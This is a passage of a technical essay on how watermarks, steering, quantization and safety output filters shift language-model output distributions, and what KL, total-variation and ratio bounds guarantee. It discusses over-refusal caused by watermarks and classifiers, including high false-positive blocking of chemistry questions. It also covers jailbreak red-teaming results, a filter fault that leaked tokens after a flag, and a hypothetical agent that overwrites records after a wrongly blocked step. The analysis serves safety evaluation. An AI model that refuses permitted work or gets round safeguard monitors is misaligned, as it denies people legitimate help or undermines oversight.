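| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2 | +43.5 | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0 | −9.1 | +1.2 red-green, +3.9 Gumbel |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Almost no change | Almost no change | More |
| Mistral 7B | Almost no change | Almost no change | More |

With the red-green watermark, some models produced more unsafe answers, up to about 200 more on economic harm and 75 more on malware. Phi-3-Mini's safety improved mainly because it refused more requests of all kinds.

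The paper reports these changes as percentages without specifying the base, but they are most likely percentage points. The 0.4% change for Llama and Mistral would then be about three of the 680 prompts. As a relative change, it would be less than one prompt unless the model had already refused more than 200, and the paper describes both models' refusal rates as low. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the harmless prompts without a watermark, so a rise of 43.5 points takes its refusal rate from about 15% to 58%.

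That result is surprising for the Gumbel scheme, which is distortion-free at the token level. If the refusals came from 680 independent draws, chance would rarely move the rate by more than 5 points. A scheme that preserves each response's distribution must keep the refusal rate at 15% when averaged over keys. Individual keys can still raise it to 58%, but at most about one key in four can do so, because otherwise the average would exceed 15% even if the other keys produced no refusals.

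Verma and colleagues attribute the shift to the red-green lists, but this doesn't explain why it is consistent. The key assigns words to the lists without regard to meaning, so it may put words typical of a refusal, such as "dangerous", on the red list and words typical of a harmful answer, such as "ingredients", on the green one. A pseudorandom key is just as likely to do the reverse. The researchers add that in models with stronger safety training, such as Phi-3-Mini, the critical words may fall on the red list more often, which leads to over-refusal. But a pseudorandom list has no connection to a model's training, and discouraging refusal words should produce fewer refusals. The explanation also can't apply to the Gumbel scheme, which caused the largest shift but has no lists.

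The red-green watermark's average distortion explains part of its effect on refusals. The paper's example responses use a bonus of 2 and a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. With those settings, the probability of a refusal rises from 15% to about 20%, averaged over keys. That accounts for roughly a third of the 14.2-point increase, but the distortion can't explain why Qwen2-7B refused less.

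### The same noise at the start of every answer

Repeated noise is a more likely cause of the Gumbel result. Chat software wraps each user's message in a template that ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. If the watermark computes its seed from only those tokens, the first token of every response gets the same noise. That token often determines whether the response is a refusal, since many refusals open with the same words. The 680 prompts would then be closer to one independent sample of the noise than to 680.

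Suppose for simplicity that the first token determines whether the model refuses. Each key in the Gumbel scheme then sets a cutoff, and the model refuses every prompt whose refusal probability is above it. If all 680 prompts had a 15% chance of refusal, the model would refuse all of them under 15% of keys and none under the rest. Real prompts have different refusal probabilities, so the model would refuse many of them when the cutoff is low and very few when it is high. The same key could raise refusals in one model and lower them in another, because models differ in their templates, their vocabularies and the words they use to refuse.

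Verma and colleagues also built a modified Gumbel scheme, which uses the noise to adjust the probabilities and then draws a token at random. It isn't distortion-free, because a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.816 on average. With two candidate tokens, this average distortion never exceeds about 8 points, so it couldn't by itself turn 15% into 58% at a single choice. Noise shared across prompts could, because if it raises the log-odds of the refusal word by 2, a refusal probability of 15% becomes 57% on every prompt. About 12% of keys raise the log-odds by at least that much. The paper doesn't make clear which version of the scheme produced the refusal figures.

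This account is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how many preceding tokens go into the seed or how many keys the experiments used. It does state that the same prompt always yields the same completion under a fixed key, and according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a repeated context violates the assumption that the random numbers are independent. Rerunning the test under 20 different keys would help to test this account, because repeated noise should raise the refusal rate under some keys and lower it under others, while a systematic effect would move it in only one direction.

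Chance effects of the key explain the truthfulness results less well. Scores fell in all four models under both watermarks, but chance should have raised some of them. Repetition within a response could lower scores consistently, and so could the modified scheme, which makes unlikely tokens more common. In a follow-up with larger models, truthfulness fell substantially for Mistral Small 24B and hardly at all for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 27B.

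If repeated noise is the cause, an operator who deploys only one key can't rely on the average over keys, because every user would get the refusal rate which that key happens to produce. Clearing the list of used contexts after each response, as SynthID-Text did in its main experiments, wouldn't help, because the noise repeats across responses. The live Gemini test is evidence against a large effect on ordinary requests, but borderline requests may be too rare to noticeably affect users' ratings.

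Verma and colleagues propose repairing the damage by generating two to four watermarked responses and keeping the one that a reward model, trained on human preferences, scores highest. They modified the standard Gumbel scheme because it can't produce different candidates for one prompt. With four candidates, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked model's in all four models, and unsafe answers fell too. But the comparison favors the watermarked models because the unwatermarked ones had only one attempt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, with or without a watermark. Selection can make up for a drop in quality, but it moves the distribution of responses further from the base model's.

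## Nearly equal distributions and what they guarantee

Few interventions leave the distribution exactly as it was. Steering, a red-green watermark and keeping the best of four candidates all change it, though often only slightly. Whether a small distance between the distributions shows that the change is safe depends on the measure used, because a distance that looks negligible for ordinary responses can still allow a rare, harmful response to become many times more likely.

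### Three distances

Suppose that an agent's work on a task can end in three ways.

| Outcome | Base model P | Altered model Q | Ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 90% | 89% | 0.99 |
| Asks for help | 9.99% | 10.9% | 1.09 |
| Deletes the user's files | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |

Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event $E$ (a set of responses), equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

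$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

Here it is 0.01, so no event becomes more or less likely by over one percentage point.

KL divergence is an average log ratio:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

In the example, $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.0011 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, total variation is at most 0.024, a bound more than twice the true value. Swapping the models raises the divergence to 0.0019 nats, because $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ weights the tenfold rise in deletions by their new frequency instead of their old one. Papers on compressed models usually put the original first, which gives little weight to anything the original rarely does.

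The maximum ratio is the largest value of $Q(y)/P(y)$, which is 10 here. If no response is more than $r$ times as likely as before, then adding up the probabilities of the responses in an event $E$ gives $Q(E) \le r\,P(E)$, however rare the event is. This limits only increases in probability, so an operator who worries that refusals will become rarer also needs a limit on $P(y)/Q(y)$.

### From one token to a long run

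Small distances per token add up over a response. If total variation is at most 0.00001 at every token, the two models can be sampled jointly, through a coupling, so that they choose the same token with probability at least 0.99999 as long as their texts still match. Over 2,000 tokens, the chance that the texts differ is then at most 0.02, so total variation for the whole response is also at most 0.02.

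KL divergence adds up exactly, if one averages over the texts that the base model writes:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\bigr].$$

A KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 2,000 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to at most about 0.32. Applying the inequality to each token before summing gives 0.007 per token and 14 for the response, which is a useless bound because total variation can never exceed 1.

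Which sum gives the better limit depends on the kind of change. Suppose a response consists of 2,000 even choices between two words, and an intervention shifts each to 51–49. Total variation is 0.01 per token, so the sum is 20, which tells us nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1. KL divergence is 0.0002 per token and 0.4 in all, which limits total variation to 0.45. The true figure is about 0.35. Now suppose the intervention instead gives each token a 1 in 100,000 chance of being something the base model would never write. The true total variation is 0.0198. The sum of total variations gives a limit of 0.02, while KL divergence gives 0.1.

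These guarantees stop being informative over long agent runs. At the same rates, a run of 100 turns with 2,000 tokens each has a KL divergence of 20 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives no information above 2 nats, which the run reaches after 10 turns, and the total variation sum reaches 1 after 50 turns. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.02 over the whole run would require 0.0000001 per token. Text returned by tools adds nothing to the KL divergence or the total variation sum, provided that each tool, such as a search engine or file system, responds to the same history in the same way for both models.

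### Harmful acts that are one in a million

Suppose the base model commits a harmful act in one response in a million. A total variation of 0.001 allows the altered model to commit it in about one response in a thousand. On a service that sends 10 million responses a day, that could mean about 10,000 harmful acts a day instead of 10. Ruling out even a doubling would require a total variation below one in a million per response, or about 0.0000000005 per token over 2,000 tokens.

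The table shows how much the choice of measure matters when each is limited to 0.0001 nats per token for 2,000 tokens.

| What stays within 0.0001 nats per token | Highest possible rate of the harmful act |
|---|---|
| KL divergence with the base model first | 18% |
| KL divergence with the altered model first | 2.2% |
| The log ratio $\log(Q/P)$ of every possible token | 1.22 in a million |

The first figure is so high because moving 18% of all responses to something the base model almost never does adds only $-\log(0.82) \approx 0.2$ nats. Log ratios also add over tokens, but the limit applies to every possible choice, not just on average, so no whole response can become more than $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as likely.

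*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives an example of the same problem. Two models are within 0.01 of each other in total variation, but the whole difference consists of verbatim copies of protected works. Many users would tolerate a 1% loss of quality, but a model that copies 1% of the time is probably unacceptable.

### Distances measured on compressed models

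Some of the clearest published distances come from quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits. Quantization changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time intervention, but the distances mean the same thing. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) measured the KL divergence and the overlap between the original and quantized models' next-token distributions. Overlap is one minus total variation. SLQ is their method, and QTIP and YAQA are earlier ones. All figures are averages per token.

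| Model and method | KL divergence, nats | Pinsker's limit on total variation | Measured total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SLQ, 5.59 bits | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QTIP, 3 bits | 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, YAQA, 4 bits | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.046 |

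Helcig and colleagues generally call a model "distribution-lossless" when the overlap is at least 99%. This standard is strict for a single token but weak for a whole response, because small differences accumulate. Even at the smallest distance in the table, the best possible coupling would keep the two models' outputs identical for only about 170 tokens on average, and the difference would add up to 8 nats over 2,000 tokens.

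The changes may still be harmless. The researchers fed 6,531 tokens of the original Qwen3-8B's answers through a compressed version and found that its top choice differed from the original's at 1.9% of positions. All the differences were minor and stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation. The test covered only 15 prompts, so it is good evidence about ordinary text but almost none about rare behavior. The overlap and KL figures also cover only the original model's ten most likely tokens at each position. A token outside those ten could become a hundred times as likely without changing either figure, if the added probability came from others outside the ten.

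KL divergence is also a poor guide to whether a change is for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared 69 quantized versions of two models. Over each full set, a higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither of them significant. The researchers set the cutoff for "closest" where the correlation stops being significant, so its disappearance there is partly built in. More telling is that KL divergence still tracked the number of answers that switched between right and wrong, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55. If $V$ of $N$ answers switch and a share $f$ of those become right, then

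$$\text{score}_Q = \text{score}_P + \frac{V}{N}(2f - 1).$$

When 60 of 1,000 answers switch, the score stays the same at $f = 0.5$ and falls by 1.2 points at $f = 0.4$. KL divergence helps predict $V$ but is little help in predicting $f$. For example, Helcig and colleagues found that on Llama 3.3 70B, YAQA had a lower KL divergence than QTIP but kept less of the original's benchmark performance (99.5% versus 99.9%).

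Very small distances between distributions are hard to measure. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's standard function is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. One test used KL divergence to choose eight layers to protect from quantization. Calculating it in BF16 led to four wrong choices, which raised the resulting model's true divergence by 9.8%.

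### Average prompts and worst prompts

All these figures are averages over some body of text. An average total variation of 0.001 is compatible with no change on 999 prompts and a complete change on the thousandth. It guarantees that at most 1% of prompts have a total variation above 0.1, but only for prompts drawn from the same source as the test. Attackers choose their own prompts, and an agent can encounter situations that no test included.

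Steering experiments show how little an average on neutral text can reveal. When an operator adds a vector $\alpha d$ to the final vector $h$ at temperature 1, the KL divergence for small $\alpha$ is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{w \sim P}\bigl(\langle d, e_w \rangle\bigr),$$

so doubling the strength quadruples it. Developers can therefore set a KL budget and scale the vector to fit, as *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) does for vectors added at earlier layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used such a budget to compare steering directions in three models. They measured the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences and then tested the models on factual questions.

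One direction pushed the models toward answering "I don't know". On questions where a model's answers were wrong and varied from sample to sample, it raised the share of these replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same KL divergence on the neutral sentences raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Sadeghi and Becker warn that interventions with equal KL divergence on neutral text can disrupt a task by different amounts.

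The change can also concentrate at a few positions within a response. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a 3-bit model and its original, compared on the same mathematics texts, differed most at words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steering for harmless purposes concentrated its effect in the first few tokens of a response, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. An average over 2,000 tokens would dilute a large change at the first token by a factor of 2,000.

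Zhao and colleagues define a watermark's distortion as the total variation distance between the original distribution and the watermarked distribution averaged over keys. They take the largest distance on any prompt instead of the average over prompts. This is the right quantity for a safety claim, but sampling prompts gives only a lower bound on it, and an upper bound requires a proof.

### Near access-freeness, a ratio bound for copyright

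Vyas, Kakade and Barak wanted a proof that a model trained on protected works would almost never copy them. To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the model $p$ with a "safe" model that never saw the work $C$. They call $p$ $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work,

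$$\max_y \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p(E \mid x) \le 2^k\, \text{safe}_C(E \mid x).$$

$E$ can be the event that the output resembles $C$. A model that was not trained on a long passage has almost no chance of generating it, so even a large multiple of that chance can be tiny.

To build such a model, developers split the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the two halves. The combined model gives each response the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

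$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{1 - D_{TV}(q_1, q_2)}.$$

The construction discards the responses that only one model favors. This turns closeness in total variation into a bound on probability ratios, so that no response is more than $1/(1 - D_{TV})$ times as likely as it is under either model. For the two models that were 0.01 apart and copied 1% of the time, this factor is 1.01, and copying practically disappears.

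In another version, the software draws a response from an ordinary model and redraws it if the log ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under a safe model exceeds a threshold. The same method would work for steering if the software drew $y$ from the steered model $Q$ and kept it with probability $\min(1, 2^k P(y)/Q(y))$, where $P$ is the base model. If the software keeps a share $\nu$ of draws, no event is more than $2^k/\nu$ times as likely as under $P$. Over thousands of tokens, however, a steered response can be many times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so a strict threshold would reject nearly every draw, and a threshold loose enough to avoid this would guarantee little.

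Vyas and colleagues tried the redrawing method on an image model that had memorized two pictures. With a threshold of 500 bits, it rejected 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. The guarantee allows the filtered model to produce a picture with up to about $2^{501}$ times the probability that a safe model would. The researchers concede that this may look pessimistic, but they estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of around $2^{-7680}$, so the filtered model's probability is still below $2^{-7000}$. A harmful act that takes only a few words can be far more likely than that to begin with. If a safe model would do it one time in a million, or about $2^{-20}$, a bound of 20 bits is loose enough to let the filtered model do it every time.

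Replacing the maximum with KL divergence brings back the earlier problem. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar bound that holds when the log ratio stays near its average with probability at least $1 - \delta$, but they have to add $\delta$ to the bound, so it isn't useful for events rarer than $\delta$.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that the worst prompt matters here too. In the method that takes the smaller probability, $k$ depends on the prompt. Suppose $q_1$ always returns a protected book when someone describes its ideas, while $q_2$ almost never does. The book is the only response both models can give, so rescaling gives it a probability of 1. Total variation is close to 1 at that prompt, so the method guarantees almost nothing there.

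### How a ratio bound composes over many queries

If no single response is more than $2^k$ times as likely as before, a series of $m$ responses can be up to $2^{mk}$ times as likely. When $k$ is 0.1 bits, this limit is 1.07 for one response and about a million for 200.

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the bound on every answer and still reveal its training data over many queries. With $k = 1$, no answer can be more than twice as likely as it is under the safe model. If the safe model answers every query with a fair coin flip, an altered model can answer each query with the next bit of its training data and stay within the bound, because that bit's probability only rises from 1/2 to 1. Someone who makes a million queries can then recover a million bits of the data.

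If each response is at most twice as likely to be harmful as before, the expected number of harmful responses among a million at most doubles. But the factors of two multiply for events that depend on a whole series of responses, such as leaking a file piece by piece or carrying out a plan over many turns.

Cohen's alternative definition compares what a user finally produces, after the whole interaction, with what the same user would have produced with a model that never saw the work. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one training example, can meet this definition if no protected content appears in more than one example. But the bound it gives on copying is weak. With a privacy parameter of 5 and 200,000 protected works, the risk of copying could be about 30 million times the risk with the safe model, and Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical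 interest.

### Loose bounds and missing measurements

An engineer could reasonably object that these bounds are too loose to use. Helcig and colleagues found that Pinsker's inequality overstated total variation by a factor of about two to seven in their measurements. Over a full response, most of the bounds allow any change in behavior, even for a compressed model whose visible changes are synonyms and commas. Requiring a useful bound would mean rejecting nearly every intervention.

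However, a sharper inequality wouldn't solve the rare-event problem. An intervention that replaces one response in a thousand with a harmful act has a total variation distance of about 0.001, and it can raise the risk of that act from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Another intervention with the same distance might change only some commas. Evaluators can't tell from the distance which change occurred, so they have to measure how often the harmful act happens.

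They can count it in new samples from the altered model, which takes a great many samples when the act is rare. They can also reuse harmful responses from an earlier evaluation of the base model, because

$$\frac{Q(E)}{P(E)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid E)}\left[\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

as long as the base model could have written every response in $E$. The evaluator runs both models over each saved response, multiplies the token probabilities and averages the ratios. A harmful response of 300 tokens that gains 0.02 nats per token becomes $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely. On a small collection, a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. The method also misses harmful responses that the base model almost never writes, and only samples from the altered model can reveal those.

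## Output filters that change only what they flag

Developers install an output filter to make certain responses rare or impossible, so they don't expect the filtered system to match the base model everywhere. The usual claim is that harmful responses never reach the user and acceptable ones arrive exactly as the model wrote them. Computer security researchers studied these two requirements decades ago for software that monitors other programs.

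### Soundness and transparency

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyzed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. One such rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far, not on what the program would do next. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and can't be undone by later steps. A rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a safety property, because a run that has left a file open may still close it.

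Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended the theory to monitors that can also insert actions, or suppress an action and let the program continue. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything observable from outside obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that outputs nothing is sound. Under the strict version of transparency, the monitor must output each of an acceptable program's actions before processing the next. A looser version requires only an equivalent sequence.

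Suppose a language model's output filter leaves unflagged responses unchanged. The filter is sound if it flags every response that the policy forbids, and transparent if it flags only those responses. Changing only flagged responses is a weaker standard than transparency, because a filter that flags every response meets it, even when the policy permits some of them.

### Replacing a response or drawing again

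Let $f$ be the probability that the filter flags the base model's response to a given prompt. Some filters replace a flagged response with a fixed refusal $r$. Others have the model draw again until a response passes, which gives

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-f} \ \text{ if } y \notin F, \qquad Q(y) = 0 \ \text{ if } y \in F.$$

Flagged responses lose a total probability of $f$ and the rest gain it, so the total variation distance is $f$. Every response that $Q$ can produce has the same ratio to $P$, which makes the KL divergence easy to calculate:

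$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = -\ln(1-f), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \infty.$$

Replacement moves all the probability of the flagged responses to the refusal. Total variation is again $f$, and $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is $(P(r)+f)\ln\frac{P(r)+f}{P(r)}$. The table is for a filter that flags 1% of responses and a base model that writes the refusal 0.1% of the time.

| Measure | Draw again | Replace with a refusal |
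|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, filtered system first | 0.0101 | 0.0264 |
| KL divergence, base model first | infinite | infinite |
| Largest ratio Q/P | 1.01 | 11 (the refusal) |

The two directions of the KL divergence differ because they measure different evidence. A single response that the filter would flag proves that the filtered system didn't produce it. A passing response could have come from either source and shifts the odds only slightly toward the filtered system. If the filter flags 0.05% of responses and resamples them, an observer needs about 2,000 passing responses to shift the odds by a factor of 2.7.

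The infinite value therefore doesn't mean the change is large. Any filter that completely blocks a response the base model can produce gives this value, even if the base model produced that response only once in a trillion times. A small value in the other direction doesn't mean the change is harmless. Suppose the base model warns about a dangerous drug interaction in one response in 10,000, and a faulty filter removes every such warning. $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is only 0.0001.

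The ratio gives a more useful guarantee. When a filter flags 1% of responses and redraws until one passes, a harmful act that it misses becomes at most 1.01 times as likely. At $f$ = 90%, the act can become up to 10 times as likely, and the software needs ten draws on average. Both designs also keep the base model's answer whenever that answer passes, so a share $1-f$ of responses match the base model's, which is the most any coupling allows.

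### False positives in chemistry

The flag rate $f$ can be far higher in one field than in traffic as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers, one to read the prompt and one to read the response, on examples generated from written rules about chemical weapons. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety measures) from 86% to less than 5% in an automated test. The table shows what else the classifiers blocked.

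| Material | Harmless or ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related user queries | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The first figure amounts to 19 conversations. If graduate-level chemistry made up 1% of traffic and the filter blocked it at the GPQA rate, that 1% would account for 0.26 of the 0.38 points. Someone who asked ten such questions would have a 95% chance of being blocked at least once, if the errors were independent. On the benchmark, a model that answers 70% of the chemistry questions correctly would score about 52% with the filter on, if the filter blocked right and wrong answers at the same rate.

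How the researchers set the filter's thresholds helps explain the pattern. They capped false positives on general conversations and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but set no separate cap for chemistry. They attribute the high false-positive rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material. In their scaling test, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

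An earlier prototype gave up much more transparency for soundness. Red teamers, whom the company invited to attack the system, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version was far more usable, though it still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

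### Lower costs and fewer refusals

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation required by using a probe that screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The larger classifier flags only about one in 110 of those. The table compares their systems and shows how much computation each uses relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
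|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. However, in its like-for-like comparison, the previous generation's rate was 0.073%, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

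The evidence for greater soundness is also weaker than it appears in the table. Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The large reduction in computation is much more certain.

False positives may still be concentrated among scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, the probe's score has a weight of 0.55 in decisions on escalated exchanges, although the larger classifier can outweigh it.

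### Deliberate false positives on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected organizations with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that route flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one. A 5% rate could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session in 20, or that one user in 20 gets one in every session.

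According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks, the queries sent to another model, by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now trigger far fewer fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model.

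Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that it knowingly blocks. Schneider described the same tradeoff, in which enforcing a rule stricter than the intended one also enforces the intended one but stops some acceptable runs. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and blocks a large fraction of the third, "low-risk dual use". The system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports a wider margin because of that model's stronger hacking skills. In the card, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

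Better classifiers can't remove the whole margin, because some requests are harmful or harmless depending on who sends them. Suppose 100 people send the same request for code that breaks into a server, and 99 of them have the owner's permission. A filter that sees only the text must either help the one without permission or refuse the other 99. Ligatti and colleagues list as a limit of their theory that a monitor may be unable to enforce a policy that depends on facts hidden from it. Programs that give verified professionals looser safeguards supply some of the missing facts.

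### Text cut off partway

A filter that waits for the complete response can replace it cleanly, but the user sees nothing until the filter finishes. Streaming filters avoid the wait. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier predicts after every token whether the full response will be harmful, and stops the stream if its score passes a threshold.

A harmful response and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if half the continuations of such an opening were harmful, ordinary training would teach a probe to give the opening a 50% chance of harm. They instead give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the opening can keep a low score. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training, which prevents one odd word from triggering a flag.

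Because a single flag ends the response, longer responses are more likely to be stopped by a false positive. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being falsely flagged, the filter would wrongly cut short 0.2% of 2,000-token responses and 9.5% of 100,000-token responses.

A streaming filter is sound only if the text before the cutoff is harmless by itself, because the user has already seen it. The software must also stop the output promptly after a flag. During red teaming of the 2025 prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the flag.

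The text after the cut can depend on how a developer requests the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a fallback model continues from the partial text when it takes over a streaming response, but starts again without seeing that text if the developer asked for the response in one piece. The same flag at the same token therefore leads to two different distributions, and an evaluator who collects responses in one piece doesn't test what streaming users get.

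### One wrong block in a 200-step task

A filter can leave nearly every message unchanged and still change the outcome of many tasks. Suppose a laboratory has an agent reorganize its chemical inventory in 200 steps, and the filter wrongly flags one step in 2,000. At step 12, the agent tries to write a table of solvents, but the filter blocks it and the software puts a refusal notice in the agent's context.

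Every later step passes the filter, so given the history $h_t$ before step $t$, each has exactly the base model's probability, $Q(y_t \mid h_t) = P(y_t \mid h_t)$. But the history now contains a refusal where the table would have been without the filter, so the agent may skip the solvents, ask for help or try to rebuild the file another way.

About 9.5% of runs contain at least one wrong block, since $1 - (1-0.0005)^{200} \approx 0.095$. The table adds invented figures for what happens after a wrong block.

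| Outcome | Runs without a block | Runs with a block | All runs with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the task | 95% | 40% | 89.8% |
| Agent overwrites the inventory records | 0.01% | 2% | 0.2% |

Here, a filter that only blocks actions makes a harmful act 20 times as likely. That can't happen under Schneider's assumptions, because the monitor terminates the program, and ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues let the program continue, but they treat its intended actions as a fixed sequence, so suppressing one doesn't alter the next. An agent reacts to the result of each step, so blocking one action can change what it does next.

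The rate of wrong blocks could be much higher in a sensitive field. If the filter flagged steps at the same rate as it flagged chemistry queries in the 2025 test, half of all runs would be blocked at least once within 20 steps.

Ending the run removes the agent's chance to react badly. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that on the company's managed agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. This can leave a job half done. For example, if an agent takes a database offline for repair and is blocked before restarting it, the database stays offline. Developers who run their own agents through the ordinary interface must remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue. Clearing the history also erases the agent's record of its earlier work.

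A fallback model keeps the task going, but it also replaces the original model on steps that weren't flagged. When a developer has turned on fallbacks, Anthropic's servers normally keep sending the conversation to the second model for about an hour after a flag. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of steps in 200-step tasks that each took less than an hour, about 5% of all steps would run on the second model.

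Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a similar effect in the Claude apps. A conversation that the filter moves to the Opus model stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. The filter also checks files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

### Alarms that arrive after the response

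A monitoring hook whose alarm can stop a response needs the same tests of soundness and transparency as any other filter.

Some monitors can't block a response because they run after the model has given it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude answers a short question about the safety of a conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A blocking filter with that rate would wrongly block 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, whereas a false positive from this monitor takes some reviewing time.

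The method can't change the response just given, but it can affect later ones. The software has to keep the question and its answer out of the conversation, or they become part of the context for the next turn. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, so an alarm now may affect how a blocking filter handles a similar request later.

### The same model in a different product

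Anthropic's launch announcement states that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. This is nearly true by construction, because the filter did nothing in those sessions. The claim would hold even if every fallback were a mistake. Judging transparency requires knowing how many of the flagged sessions were harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, describes the filters as quite sensitive, based on examples that users posted online.

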